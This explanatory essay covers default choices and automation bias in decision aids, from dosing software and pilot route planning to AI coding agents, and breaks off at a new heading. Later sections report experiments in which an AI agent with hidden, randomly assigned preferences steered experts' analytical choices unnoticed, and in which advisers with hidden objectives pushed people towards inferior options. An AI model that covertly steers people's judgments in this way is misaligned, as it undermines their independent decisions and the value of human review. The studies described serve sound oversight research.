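# Default choices in automated decision aids and the risks of automatic selection

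## What it means for a decision aid to choose first

A decision aid is a system that gives information, advice or a chosen option to a person who has formal authority over a decision. Hospitals use such aids for prescribing, airlines for avoiding collisions, courts for assessing defendants and armed forces for identifying targets. Programmers now work with AI agents that propose commands and sometimes run them. Many aids only provide information, but others choose an option before the person in charge has weighed the case, and that choice stands unless the person changes it.

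Suppose a clinician is ordering an antibiotic for a patient with weak kidneys. The kidneys clear the drug, so the safe dose depends on how well they work. The hospital's ordering software can calculate that dose, and a designer could build the order form in at least five ways.

In the simplest version, the screen shows the latest kidney result and a dosing table, and the clinician works out the dose and types it into an empty field. A slightly more helpful version prints "500 mg every 12 hours" beside the empty field. This is a suggestion, an option that the aid proposes but that takes effect only if the person chooses it, here by typing it in.

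Prescribing software might enter 500 mg in the dose field. If the clinician signs the form without changing the dose, the patient gets 500 mg. A default is an option that takes effect unless the person changes it, and preselection means that the aid fills in or marks one option as the default before the person has decided. An empty field also has a default in a sense, because a form without a dose produces no order, but nobody receives a drug because a clinician overlooked an empty field. An override is a decision that departs from the option the aid proposed or selected, such as replacing the 500 mg with 250 mg.

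The software can also send the order itself. It might queue the order and show a two-minute countdown with a "stop" button. The countdown is a veto window, a limited time in which the person can stop the aid before it carries out an option. Or the software might send the order at once and leave a note in the chart. Both are forms of automatic execution, in which the aid carries out its selected option without waiting for approval.

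A countdown is easy to confuse with an approval prompt, which is a request that the person accept or refuse one option before the aid carries it out, because the two could look almost identical on a screen. But if the clinician is called away to another patient before responding, the aid sends the drug when the countdown ends, whereas with an approval prompt it would send nothing.

### Ten levels

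Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described this range of arrangements in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater vehicles that a person operates from a distance while a computer handles part of the work. They set out ten levels, each a different way of dividing a task between the person and the computer. According to Sheridan's later account in *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the levels were a reply to the tendency at the time to speak as if a system was either automated or not.

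The original table ran to three pages. Most readers know the scale in a condensed form with one line per level, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Inagaki (2003) reproduces the list as Sheridan gave it in 1992 in *Adaptive Automation*. The table below paraphrases that list, and its last column applies each level to the antibiotic order.

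| Level | What the computer does | If the clinician does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No order goes out |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No order goes out |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | No order goes out |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No order goes out |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No order goes out |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then carries it out | The order goes out when the time ends |
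| 7 | Carries it out, then always informs the person | The order has gone, and the clinician hears of it |
| 8 | Carries it out, and informs the person only if asked | The order has gone, and the clinician must ask to find out |
| 9 | Carries it out, and informs the person if the computer so decides | The order has gone, and the clinician may never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | The order has gone, and the clinician had no part in it |

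Decision aids move from suggesting to selecting in steps between levels 4 and 7. At level 4, the computer shows the clinician one option instead of several, but the clinician still has to order it. At level 5, the computer prepares the complete action and needs only the clinician's approval to carry it out. At level 6, it treats the lack of a response as approval. At level 7, it acts without waiting for a response.

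The preselected dose has no level of its own, which is awkward, since it is probably the commonest way for an aid to choose first. For the order as a whole the form works like level 5, because nothing leaves the screen until the clinician signs. For the dose it works more like level 6. The 500 mg will go through unless the clinician steps in, and the time for stepping in ends with the clinician's own signature. That signature also covers the drug, the route and the duration, so it is weaker evidence of a decision about the dose than a yes to a prompt about the dose alone would be. (Why people so often leave a filled-in value alone is a separate matter, with its own research.)

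Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, draws some of these distinctions more sharply by treating the aid as a subordinate to whom a supervisor delegates work. A subordinate with authority to recommend proposes a course, and the supervisor decides which course to take and who will carry it out. A subordinate whose authority is subject to approval carries out the course itself, but only after the supervisor agrees. A third kind of subordinate may proceed until the supervisor intervenes, perhaps after an agreed lag, as in the veto window. Miller warns that the supervisor may not intervene in time, and that a late intervention could itself make the system unstable. Miller's list also includes an aid that stays quiet while the person starts planning and then offers criticism, which the ten levels leave out because every level above the first begins with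 the computer's options.

### Four stages, and the trouble with a single ladder

The levels describe how much authority the computer has but barely specify which functions that authority covers. Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by separating four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each of them anywhere from not at all to completely, and can combine different levels in one system. The antibiotic software might fetch the kidney result by itself (acquisition), use it to estimate how fast the patient clears the drug (analysis), pick 500 mg (selection) and send the order to the pharmacy (implementation). A hospital could fully automate the fetching and estimating and leave the picking entirely to the clinician.

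The objection to rating automation on a single scale is that one number doesn't show which functions the machine has taken over. Suppose two hospitals both report that their software works at level 4. At one, clinicians see every laboratory result and then a suggested dose. At the other, the software suggests the same dose but shows only the results it rates as relevant, so clinicians have less information with which to judge the suggestion.

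Such filtering exists in aviation. Inagaki describes aircraft in which the fire bell stays silent if an engine catches fire during take-off until, for instance, the aircraft reaches 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since it reached the speed at which the crew must commit to flying. There are good reasons to delay the alarm. Although the filter doesn't select an action, it determines what the pilots know when they select theirs.

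Miller extends the objection, adding that automation also increases when the aid gets a broader task or more resources. An assistant told to get you to Los Angeles on Monday makes many more decisions than one told to book a particular kind of flight through a particular website, even if both need your approval. Similarly, approval prompts for a dose and for a whole treatment plan are both level 5, but a clinician who accepts the plan accepts dozens of choices with one click.

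Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the ladder for another reason: it implies that more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman proposes plotting the two on separate axes and aiming for high levels of both in most complex tasks. For example, a dosing screen could calculate the expected drug level in the blood for any dose and redraw the curve as the clinician adjusts the dose. Such a screen would be highly automated and still give the clinician finer control than a paper table.

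The point holds against anyone who reads the levels as steps towards full autonomy, but it is less clear that the levels' originators read them that way. Shneiderman also argues that full automation remains the underlying goal of the four-stage model, which is hard to reconcile with the model's own criteria. Parasuraman and colleagues judge a design first by its consequences for human performance, and then by factors such as reliability and the harm a bad outcome would do. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* later adds that the 1978 report was never intended to guide design. The scale still works well as a vocabulary, but it cannot determine how much an aid should do in a given job.

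### Automation bias

People may stop looking for an answer once a decision aid has given them one. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of finding and weighing evidence oneself. The term comes from work in the 1990s by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, much of it on flight crews and simulated flying tasks. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes a research programme built around two kinds of error.

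A commission error is following an aid's output when it is wrong. In Skitka's account, the person either fails to check the output against other available information or follows it despite that information. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. In the antibiotic example, suppose the software based its 500 mg dose on last week's kidney result, and this morning's result, which is one tab away, is much worse. A clinician who signs for 500 mg has made a commission error. Now suppose the dose is right, but the patient already takes a drug that reacts badly with this antibiotic, and the software's interaction checker has no entry for the pair. A clinician who doesn't read the medication list because no warning appeared has made an omission error.

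Commission errors and omission errors need different evidence. A commission error means following an aid's wrong directive, so it can occur only where there is an aid. People also miss events without an aid, so to show that an aid causes omissions, a researcher has to compare how often people miss the same events with and without it. Skitka's group built an experiment to make this comparison.

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave what became the standard definition of automation bias, calling the automated cue a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out that this definition implies the person had contrary evidence within reach. If this morning's kidney result had not come back from the laboratory, the clinician who signed for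 500 mg would have made the same mistake with the same consequences, but it would not have been automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of the bias. In the weak form, which they regard as close to negligence, the person never consults the contrary evidence, as when the clinician leaves the tab unopened. In the strong form, which they regard as deference, an excessive transfer of trust, the person knows about the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because displaying the new result more prominently might help a clinician who had not looked at it but would do little for one who had looked and assumed that the software was right. In practice, the two forms may be hard to tell apart. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat automation bias and complacency, where people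 monitoring a machine become less attentive, as overlapping phenomena in which attention plays the central part.

Following an aid can still be reasonable. Skitka grants that automated aids are generally accurate, and someone who follows a good one will usually be right. Reliance becomes a problem when people don't adjust it as the evidence changes.

### Authority and influence

Formal authority is the right to make the final decision. The clinician has it here, because they may change the dose and the software may not stop them. Influence is how far the outcome depends on the clinician's own judgment. One test is whether the clinician would have noticed and corrected the dose if the software had filled in 750 mg instead of 500. If so, the clinician was deciding. If they would have signed for 750 mg just as readily, the software set the dose and the clinician only signed for it, though the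 hospital's records would look the same in both cases.

The ten levels measure a system's authority, which can differ from its influence on the decision. Inagaki places the aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS at level 4, where a system only suggests an action, because it cannot move the aircraft and because pilots may disregard its advice when they are definitely sure that it is wrong. But pilots are supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of hearing "climb". That leaves little time to become definitely sure the advice is wrong, so they nearly always follow it, which may be right in such an emergency.

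The outcome of an automatic decision can also follow a person's judgment closely. A clinician might write a standing rule that patients with a given kidney result get a given dose, and let the software place each order without confirmation. The clinician has then exercised judgment in advance, by writing the rule.

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that decision aids can lead operators to give up a sense of responsibility because they see the automation as in charge, even when the final decision is formally theirs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

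That result can also have causes other than bias. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss Lavender, a system the Israel Defense Forces used to produce lists of potential targets in Gaza. According to the reporting they cite, analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a name before approving it. To the extent that the analysts could not reasonably have checked the names in the time they had, Jovchevski and colleagues call this wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. The distinction seems right, and it matters in practice because training may help people who could check but do not, but it cannot help people whose workload makes checking impossible.

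American regulation of clinical software depends on the same distinction between authority and influence. *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that such software does not count as a medical device if it meets all the statutory criteria. One criterion is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. This criterion concerns influence, but it applies to the software's intended use, not to how clinicians actually use it.

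In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration loosened its reading of a neighbouring criterion. It intends not to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate", which it did not define. The legal news service JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the revised guidance also removed a discussion of automation level, automation bias and time pressure. The agency had previously considered these factors when judging whether software merely supports a clinician. The guidance still requires independent review but includes less about the conditions in which a clinician is likely to skip it.

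## How a ready-made answer changes the search for alternatives

A person reviewing a machine's answer independently has to look for alternatives as well as check the answer for mistakes. Seeing the answer first can change that search. Layton, Smith and McCoy studied this effect in 30 airline pilots who had to route flights around storms (*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, 1994).

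### Three versions of one tool

Airline crews often have to change route in flight because a storm has moved or an airport has closed. The new route should avoid bad weather without wasting fuel or time, and the crew has to choose it using forecasts that may be wrong.

The researchers built a planning tool with two screens. One showed a map with the aircraft, its possible routes and either the current weather or the forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the turbulence along each route, the fuel that would remain on arrival and the arrival time. The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each of three versions of the tool.

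In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigational fix after another (the named points that airways connect), and the computer worked out altitudes, fuel and times. The asking version added a search to the sketching function. The pilot set limits on turbulence and rain, and the computer found the shortest route within them. The receiving version had both functions and also displayed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan. The computer allowed no forecast turbulence or rain on that route. Under the instructions, these pilots could accept the computer's route, keep the original or develop their own.

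Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. For each group of ten, the table gives the number of pilots who worked out routes in more than one general direction (north and south of a storm, for example) and the number who chose the route or direction that the computer proposed to the receiving group. The sketching group never saw the computer's proposal, so its figures for the second count show how many pilots chose that route or direction unaided.

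| | Sketching | Asking | Receiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: explored more than one direction | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 2: explored more than one direction | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 2: chose the computer's direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 3: explored more than one direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's (poor) route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 4: explored more than one direction | 6 | 5 | 9 |
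| Case 4: chose the computer's direction | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### Building a route and checking one

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of the storms, but they differed in how much room they left. The computer's route turned south again close to the edge of the storm, and 18 of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer took it. Six of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes stayed further north. The sketchers also considered more alternatives, with six of them comparing several specific routes, versus one pilot in each of the other groups.

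Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to what each version made the pilots look at. Sketchers had to choose their route one leg at a time. Once past the northern side of the storm, they reached a fix where they could either turn towards the destination at once or continue east for another leg. To decide, they zoomed in on the map and saw how close the early turn came to the storm's forecast position. They then began to consider that the forecast might be wrong. One wondered what would happen "if the system moved further north and the thunderstorms started to pop up". The sketchers then chose the wider path.

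A pilot with a finished route never had to decide anything at that fix. The 18 who took the computer's route viewed it on the map of the whole country, saw that it cleared the storm and accepted it. Only five of the ten pilots in the receiving group displayed the airways, whereas every sketcher did. One pilot in the asking group set his limits and got a northern route. He noted that it was shorter and left plenty of fuel, then selected it and showed no sign of doubting the forecast.

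Layton and colleagues call labels such as "overreliance" shallow because they don't identify what in the design led the pilots to act as they did. Their own explanation does, and it suggests expecting trouble when the reason for doubt is visible only on close inspection. But they worked it out after seeing the results. They had expected pilots with a ready-made route to think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that this would matter in Case 1, and they admit to having made the same oversight as the pilots. Because they drew the explanation from Case 1, that case cannot also count as a test of it.

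None of the routes in Case 1 was unreasonable, but sketching had drawbacks. Two sketchers left the original route later than they should have, which wasted fuel. The drawbacks were clearer in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet with storms across its path. There were tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south, but the southern storm looked smaller, which made a southern detour tempting. Four of the ten sketchers went south, on routes that used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Nine pilots in the asking group and all ten in the receiving group went north.

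Three sketchers had never displayed the winds, although the sketchers had again explored more than anyone else. Eight of them worked out routes in both directions, so at least two of the four who went south had compared the two directions first. Looking at more alternatives doesn't help much if the person leaves out the information that distinguishes them, and here the computer had taken the winds into account.

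### When the computer's route was poor

The researchers designed Case 3 around a weakness in the computer's search, which treated forecasts as fact. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced scattered thunderstorms, some reaching 43,000 feet, above the aircraft's ceiling of 33,000. When the computer looked for a route with no forecast turbulence or rain, it found one to the east, which the receiving group saw first. This route ran between two severe storms that could have merged, since summer storms in Texas are volatile. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the computer found a western route, which the researchers considered much more reasonable.

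One pilot in the sketching group, three in the asking group and four in the receiving group chose the eastern route. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same pilots by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one. Even if the version of the tool made no difference, randomly assigning pilots to groups of ten would produce a gap at least that wide about three times in ten. Layton and colleagues report significance tests for the differences in Cases 1 and 2, but not for this result.

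The four pilots in the receiving group who accepted the route had given it some thought first. Nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups and the reverse of the pattern in Case 1. Perhaps pilots look more closely at a route that passes between two storms.

Several pilots who considered an alternative still chose the computer's eastern route. They produced a western route, either by sketching it or by relaxing the limits on the search. When they displayed the turbulence forecast, they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the western route and rejected it on that criterion alone. No other alternative occurred to them, so they went back to the eastern route without asking what was wrong with it.

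That criterion also favoured the computer's route, because the computer had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence and the display showed forecast turbulence. The danger in the east was that the forecast might be wrong, which the display could not show. One pilot who had followed these steps said in the debriefing that he would prefer the western route to the one he had selected. He could evidently judge the two routes, but something about how he had compared them kept him from using that judgment.

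The sketcher who chose the eastern route made a similar mistake, although he had been given no suggestion. At each fix, he picked the next fix that kept him further from the nearest storm, and he never compared the whole eastern and western routes. He also planned the start of the flight from the forecast map, which showed storms south of Pueblo that were not there yet. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Planning leg by leg had made pilots more cautious in Case 1, but it led this pilot between two severe storms. Another sketcher avoided the gap by flying all the way round the storms to the east, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

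Layton and colleagues conclude from such cases that "keep the person involved" is too simple a design rule. Sketching kept the pilots thoroughly involved and led nine out of ten to avoid the computer's poor route, but it also left some struggling to find a good one, and two made six attempts each.

### What kind of evidence this is

In Case 4, the pilots had two defensible choices. An isolated storm near Dallas blocked the route of a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. Passing north of it was quicker but broke the common rule of thumb that pilots should fly upwind of thunderstorms. Passing south took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel, which ten of the 30 pilots thought was justified by the extra safety. The computer proposed the northern route. Seven pilots in the group that received this proposal chose that route, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference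 too small to mean much.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether receiving an answer unasked is worse than asking for one. In Case 3 the asking and receiving groups differed by one pilot, and in Case 1 equal numbers from each group took the computer's route. The differences were larger between pilots who could get a finished route and those who had to build one.

The study also did not directly test preselection, because the computer's route was only a suggestion, like the "500 mg" printed beside an empty dose field. Layton and colleagues write that some pilots accepted the eastern route "by default", meaning that it was the one left after the pilots had rejected the other. The suggestion alone changed what the pilots examined. Preselecting an option may add further effects, which have their own psychological causes.

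*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the researchers repeated the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground. In 1997 Smith, McCoy and Layton analysed the two groups together and concluded that a computer's suggestion can significantly affect how people assess a situation and weigh the alternatives if it comes early in their own thinking. With 57 participants, a few unusual pilots are less likely to have produced the pattern. But the dispatchers used the same tool on the same cases, only one of which contained a poor suggestion, so the repetition cannot show how people would respond to other kinds of bad advice.

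A similar contrast between building and checking appears in recent work on AI agents. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Participants with more expertise tended to break the task into parts and examine what the agent produced for each, which looks a lot like planning leg by leg, and they finished less. However, participants chose how much to delegate, so the invalid solutions may partly reflect the kind of people who chose to delegate more.

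### An agent whose preferences depended on a coin

Researchers can measure a machine's influence directly by varying its answer at random and seeing whether people's decisions vary with it. Doing this in a hospital, by showing a dose of 500 mg to some clinicians and 750 mg to others, would be dangerous. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a trial of this kind that avoided the danger by using an invented problem and decisions with no wrong answer.

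*How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examines the assumption that when an expert hands work to an agent, the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert still makes the important decisions. The trial used Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing causes another, worked with the agent for about an hour. They analysed data about a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. Each participant had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and then recommend whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it.

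*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists five judgment calls the analysts had to make, each with two reasonable options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms' productivity levels, adjusted for other differences, or changes in productivity over time. They had to decide whether to assess the whole membership or only enrolled farms, and whether to give large producers more weight. The fifth call was what to recommend.

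For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the participants did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

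On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference for an option raised the probability that a participant would choose it by 72 percentage points, from roughly 14% to roughly 86%, so the coin determined the result of most of these decisions.

The effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and could have been chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the four analytical leans alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An analyst who deferred to the agent only on technical details and made the recommendation independently could therefore still be working from an estimate that the agent's preferences had shaped.

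According to KIberblick, nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned. Participants who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendations as the others. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, adds that none of research experience, self-rated expertise or lower trust in AI reliably reduced the effect. This seems at odds with the study that Iqbal reports, in which expertise helped, but the tasks differ. Expertise helps people catch an invalid solution, and it protects them less when both options are valid and the agent argues competently for one of them.

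The trial's conditions probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of programming with agents, notes that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences and tested only one model on one task. The participants also knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had worked as analysts for two years or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the registration somewhat, though a 72-point effect hardly depends on the choice of analysis.

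Even without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of the researchers' runs, KIberblick reports. Coin flips spread the agent's influence evenly across the two sides, but in ordinary use many analysts would be pushed in the same direction, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation. The researchers warn of such a false consensus, according to IT之家.

### Persuaded, or going along

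Participants might have followed the agent because it convinced them, or because they had no view and left its choice unchanged. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't settle which, and there is evidence for both explanations.

The best sign of persuasion comes from participants who had already taken a side. When the agent argued for the other option, 60% of them switched. Its opposition raised the switching rate by 53 points, which implies that about 7% switched when it agreed with them. Some of those who switched may have deferred to an adviser they assumed knew better, without finding the argument itself convincing.

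In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and the researchers think many participants had no opinion yet for it to change. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which looks more like acceptance than a change of mind. The agent's preference was formally a suggestion, but an agent that writes the code can build its preferred option into the analysis if nobody objects, so in these cases the suggestion may have worked more like a default.

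Participants' later explanations do not show whether the agent had convinced them. After the task they recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People would repeat the agent's arguments if it had convinced them, but also if they had gone along without much thought and then needed a reason.

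Participants who left the agent out of their explanations may still have been aware of its influence. An analyst explaining why she measured yield per hectare will normally talk about yields and hectares, whoever first suggested the measure. But a reader of the participants' explanations would have little chance of detecting the agent's part in them.

How much of an AI assistant's wording people keep can be a poor guide to whether they accept its recommendation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) studied a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks. Analysts who deleted the assistant's recommendation still kept a median of 94.2% of its draft text, compared with 97.2% for those who kept the recommendation.

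Measuring people's preferences before and after the advice gives better evidence of persuasion. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues did this with 233 people. Participants rated four options for a financial or emotional decision, consulted an AI adviser, and rated the options again. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and they raised the odds that a participant would prefer it roughly five- to eightfold. Because their ratings changed, these participants did more than let a choice stand. But they were choosing fitness trackers or deciding how to handle a quarrel with a friend, and their advisers were set up to mislead them, so the result doesn't show that the analysts were persuaded too.

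An analyst who signs off on a ready-made answer may have been convinced by a one-sided argument or may never have formed a view. The distinction matters little to anyone who treats the signature as an independent check, since in both cases a coin flip would have changed what the analyst signed. It matters more for the remedy, because an analyst who was convinced needs to hear the other side, while one who never formed a view needs a reason to form one.

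The analysts also agreed with the agent much more often than the pilots agreed with the computer in Case 4 of the flight-planning experiment, where both options were again defensible. The pilots had years of experience flying around storms and a rule of thumb that went against the computer's route, which the computer gave without arguing for it. The analysts were new to farming and heard an argument for one option. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell which of these differences mattered most, but a trial could vary them separately.

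The agent improved the work in other ways. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws in method or coding, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Of the 61 analysts recruited, 50 used the agent, so the comparison group was probably only eleven people. Still, the improvement is large, and it resembles Case 2, where the computer helped pilots avoid a slower route. Withholding the answer altogether would lose these benefits.

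Three studies propose ways to keep the computer's help while widening the search for alternatives, but none tested its proposal. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should work out the best route in each general direction, so that the pilot has to examine the weather to choose between them. They warn, however, that pilots who see several routes may consider only those and miss a better one that the computer left out. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could make the best case for each option, or ask for the expert's view first. *Everything but the Software* proposes recording the alternatives and the person's reasons before accepting an agent's recommendation.

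## Why a preselected option tends to stand

The pilots who took the computer's route had to select it themselves. A preselected option takes effect even if the user does nothing, and people leave such options in place more often than expected from their preferences. Psychologists call this the default effect.

The best-known example concerns organ donation. In an online experiment, Johnson and Goldstein asked people whether they would be donors and varied which answer was the default. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 82% agreed to donate when donating was the default, 42% when not donating was the default, and 79% when they had to choose without a default. Compared with having no default, the default in favour of donation raised agreement by only three percentage points, while the default against it lowered agreement by 37. Defaults also affect decisions about real money. Madrian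 and Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when joining was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up.

An ordering form that fills in the dose the clinician would have picked anyway changes little, like the default in favour of donation. A form that fills in a bad dose is closer to the default against donation.

### Effort, advice and loss

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, work with three explanations, which they call ease, endorsement and endowment.

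The most obvious reason a preselected option tends to stand is that accepting it is easier than changing it. A clinician who accepts a preselected dose of 500 mg just signs the form, while one who doubts it has to find the kidney test result, work out another dose and type it in. The typing takes little effort, but changing a default requires an alternative, and arriving at one is most of the work of deciding.

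Endorsement means that people read the default as advice. The clinician may suppose that the hospital's pharmacists chose 500 mg for a good reason, and often they did. But the number could also be left over from the patient's last order, or be the software company's original setting that nobody reviewed, and the dose field doesn't show which.

Through endowment, a preselected option becomes the reference point for judging gains and losses, and people tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose a form preselects a dose of 500 mg, and the alternative is 250 mg. The higher dose cures slightly more infections, the lower one is slightly safer for the kidneys, and the clinician considers the two advantages equal. Going down to 250 mg loses some chance of a cure and gains some safety. If the clinician gives losses twice the weight of gains, they stay at 500 mg. Had the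 form started at 250 mg, the same clinician with the same evidence would have stayed there, because going up would have meant losing some safety.

People may also keep a preselected option because they fear blame for overruling the machine, depending on who answers for the result. A signed form does not show why someone kept the option, and different causes need different changes. For example, making the field faster to edit would reduce the effort of changing the number, but the number would look just as much like advice.

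### How large the effect is

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). If half of people would pick an option unprompted, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 77% when the option is the default. A summary from Columbia Business School, where three of the researchers worked, reports a 27 percent increase, which probably means percentage points.

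Most of the studies found that people moved towards the default, several found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from it. Effects were larger for consumer choices, smaller for environmental ones, and larger where the default worked through endorsement or endowment. Because the studies also differed in many other ways, these comparisons are weak evidence about causes. If endorsement does strengthen defaults, that matters for decision aids, because a dose that software has calculated for a particular patient looks more like advice than almost any other default.

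The average of 0.68 may be too high. Journals prefer positive results, and when studies that found no effect go unpublished, the average of the published ones is higher than the true effect. In 2022 this problem led to a public dispute about nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and reminders and clearer labels are others. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) recounts that Mertens and colleagues averaged 447 effects from 212 publications and got 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) adjusted that average for the missing studies and got 0.04, while another team got −0.01.

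Maier and colleagues concluded that no evidence remained for nudges as a tool for changing behaviour. They also found that results varied so widely within nearly every category that some nudges might still work. The research-methods blog Data Colada objected to averaging such different interventions, and in their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation was an important issue. If the objection is sound, it undermines both the uncorrected average of 0.43 and the bias-corrected average of 0.04. An average over reminders, labels and defaults predicts very little about the effect of a default in a dose field.

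The evidence for defaults has held up better in this dispute than the evidence for most nudges. The team that estimated an effect of −0.01 named defaults as an exception to its advice not to expect large and consistent effects. But the 58 default studies came from a literature with the same incentives, and *The Limits of Defaults* notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early studies. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, have since extended the criticism to the environmental field, where Jachimowicz and colleagues had already found defaults weaker. Defaults do seem to matter often, but it seems unsafe to apply the 0.68 estimate to a hospital, because professionals checking a machine's answer are in a different position from employees choosing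 pension plans. Their case requires a description of how a person combines the machine's answer with their own.

### Averaging two estimates

For quantities such as doses, prices or grades, the simplest description is a weighted average:

final judgment = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × machine's estimate

The weight w runs from 0, where the machine's figure has no influence, to 1, where the person adopts it outright. Suppose a clinician would have prescribed 300 mg unaided, but sees the software's figure of 500 mg and prescribes 450 mg. The clinician has moved 150 mg of the 200 mg difference, so w is 0.75 (0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 500 = 450). If the software had shown 750 mg instead, the same weight would have raised the final dose by about 188 mg. The weight measures the software's influence on the decision, regardless of the clinician's formal authority.

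Giving the software's estimate a high weight can be sensible. Suppose the clinician's estimates are typically off by 100 mg and the software's by 50 mg, and that their errors are unrelated and not biased high or low. The weight that minimizes the average squared error is then 100² / (100² + 50²), or 0.8. Over many patients, a clinician who used this weight would do better than either the clinician or the software alone. But when the software's estimate is 250 mg too high, that clinician's final dose will be 200 mg too high, even if their own estimate was perfect. And if the clinician and the software both relied on last week's kidney result, their errors are related and averaging reduces them much less.

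The formula assumes that the person has made their own estimate, which is a problem when an option is preselected. If the machine recommends 500 mg and a clinician chooses 450 mg, the weight is 0.75 if the clinician's own estimate was 300 mg and 0.5 if it was 400 mg. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record the clinician's estimate before showing the machine's. The formula also gives a weight of 1 to every clinician who signs for the preselected 500 mg, including any who never formed their own estimate.

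### A race between answers

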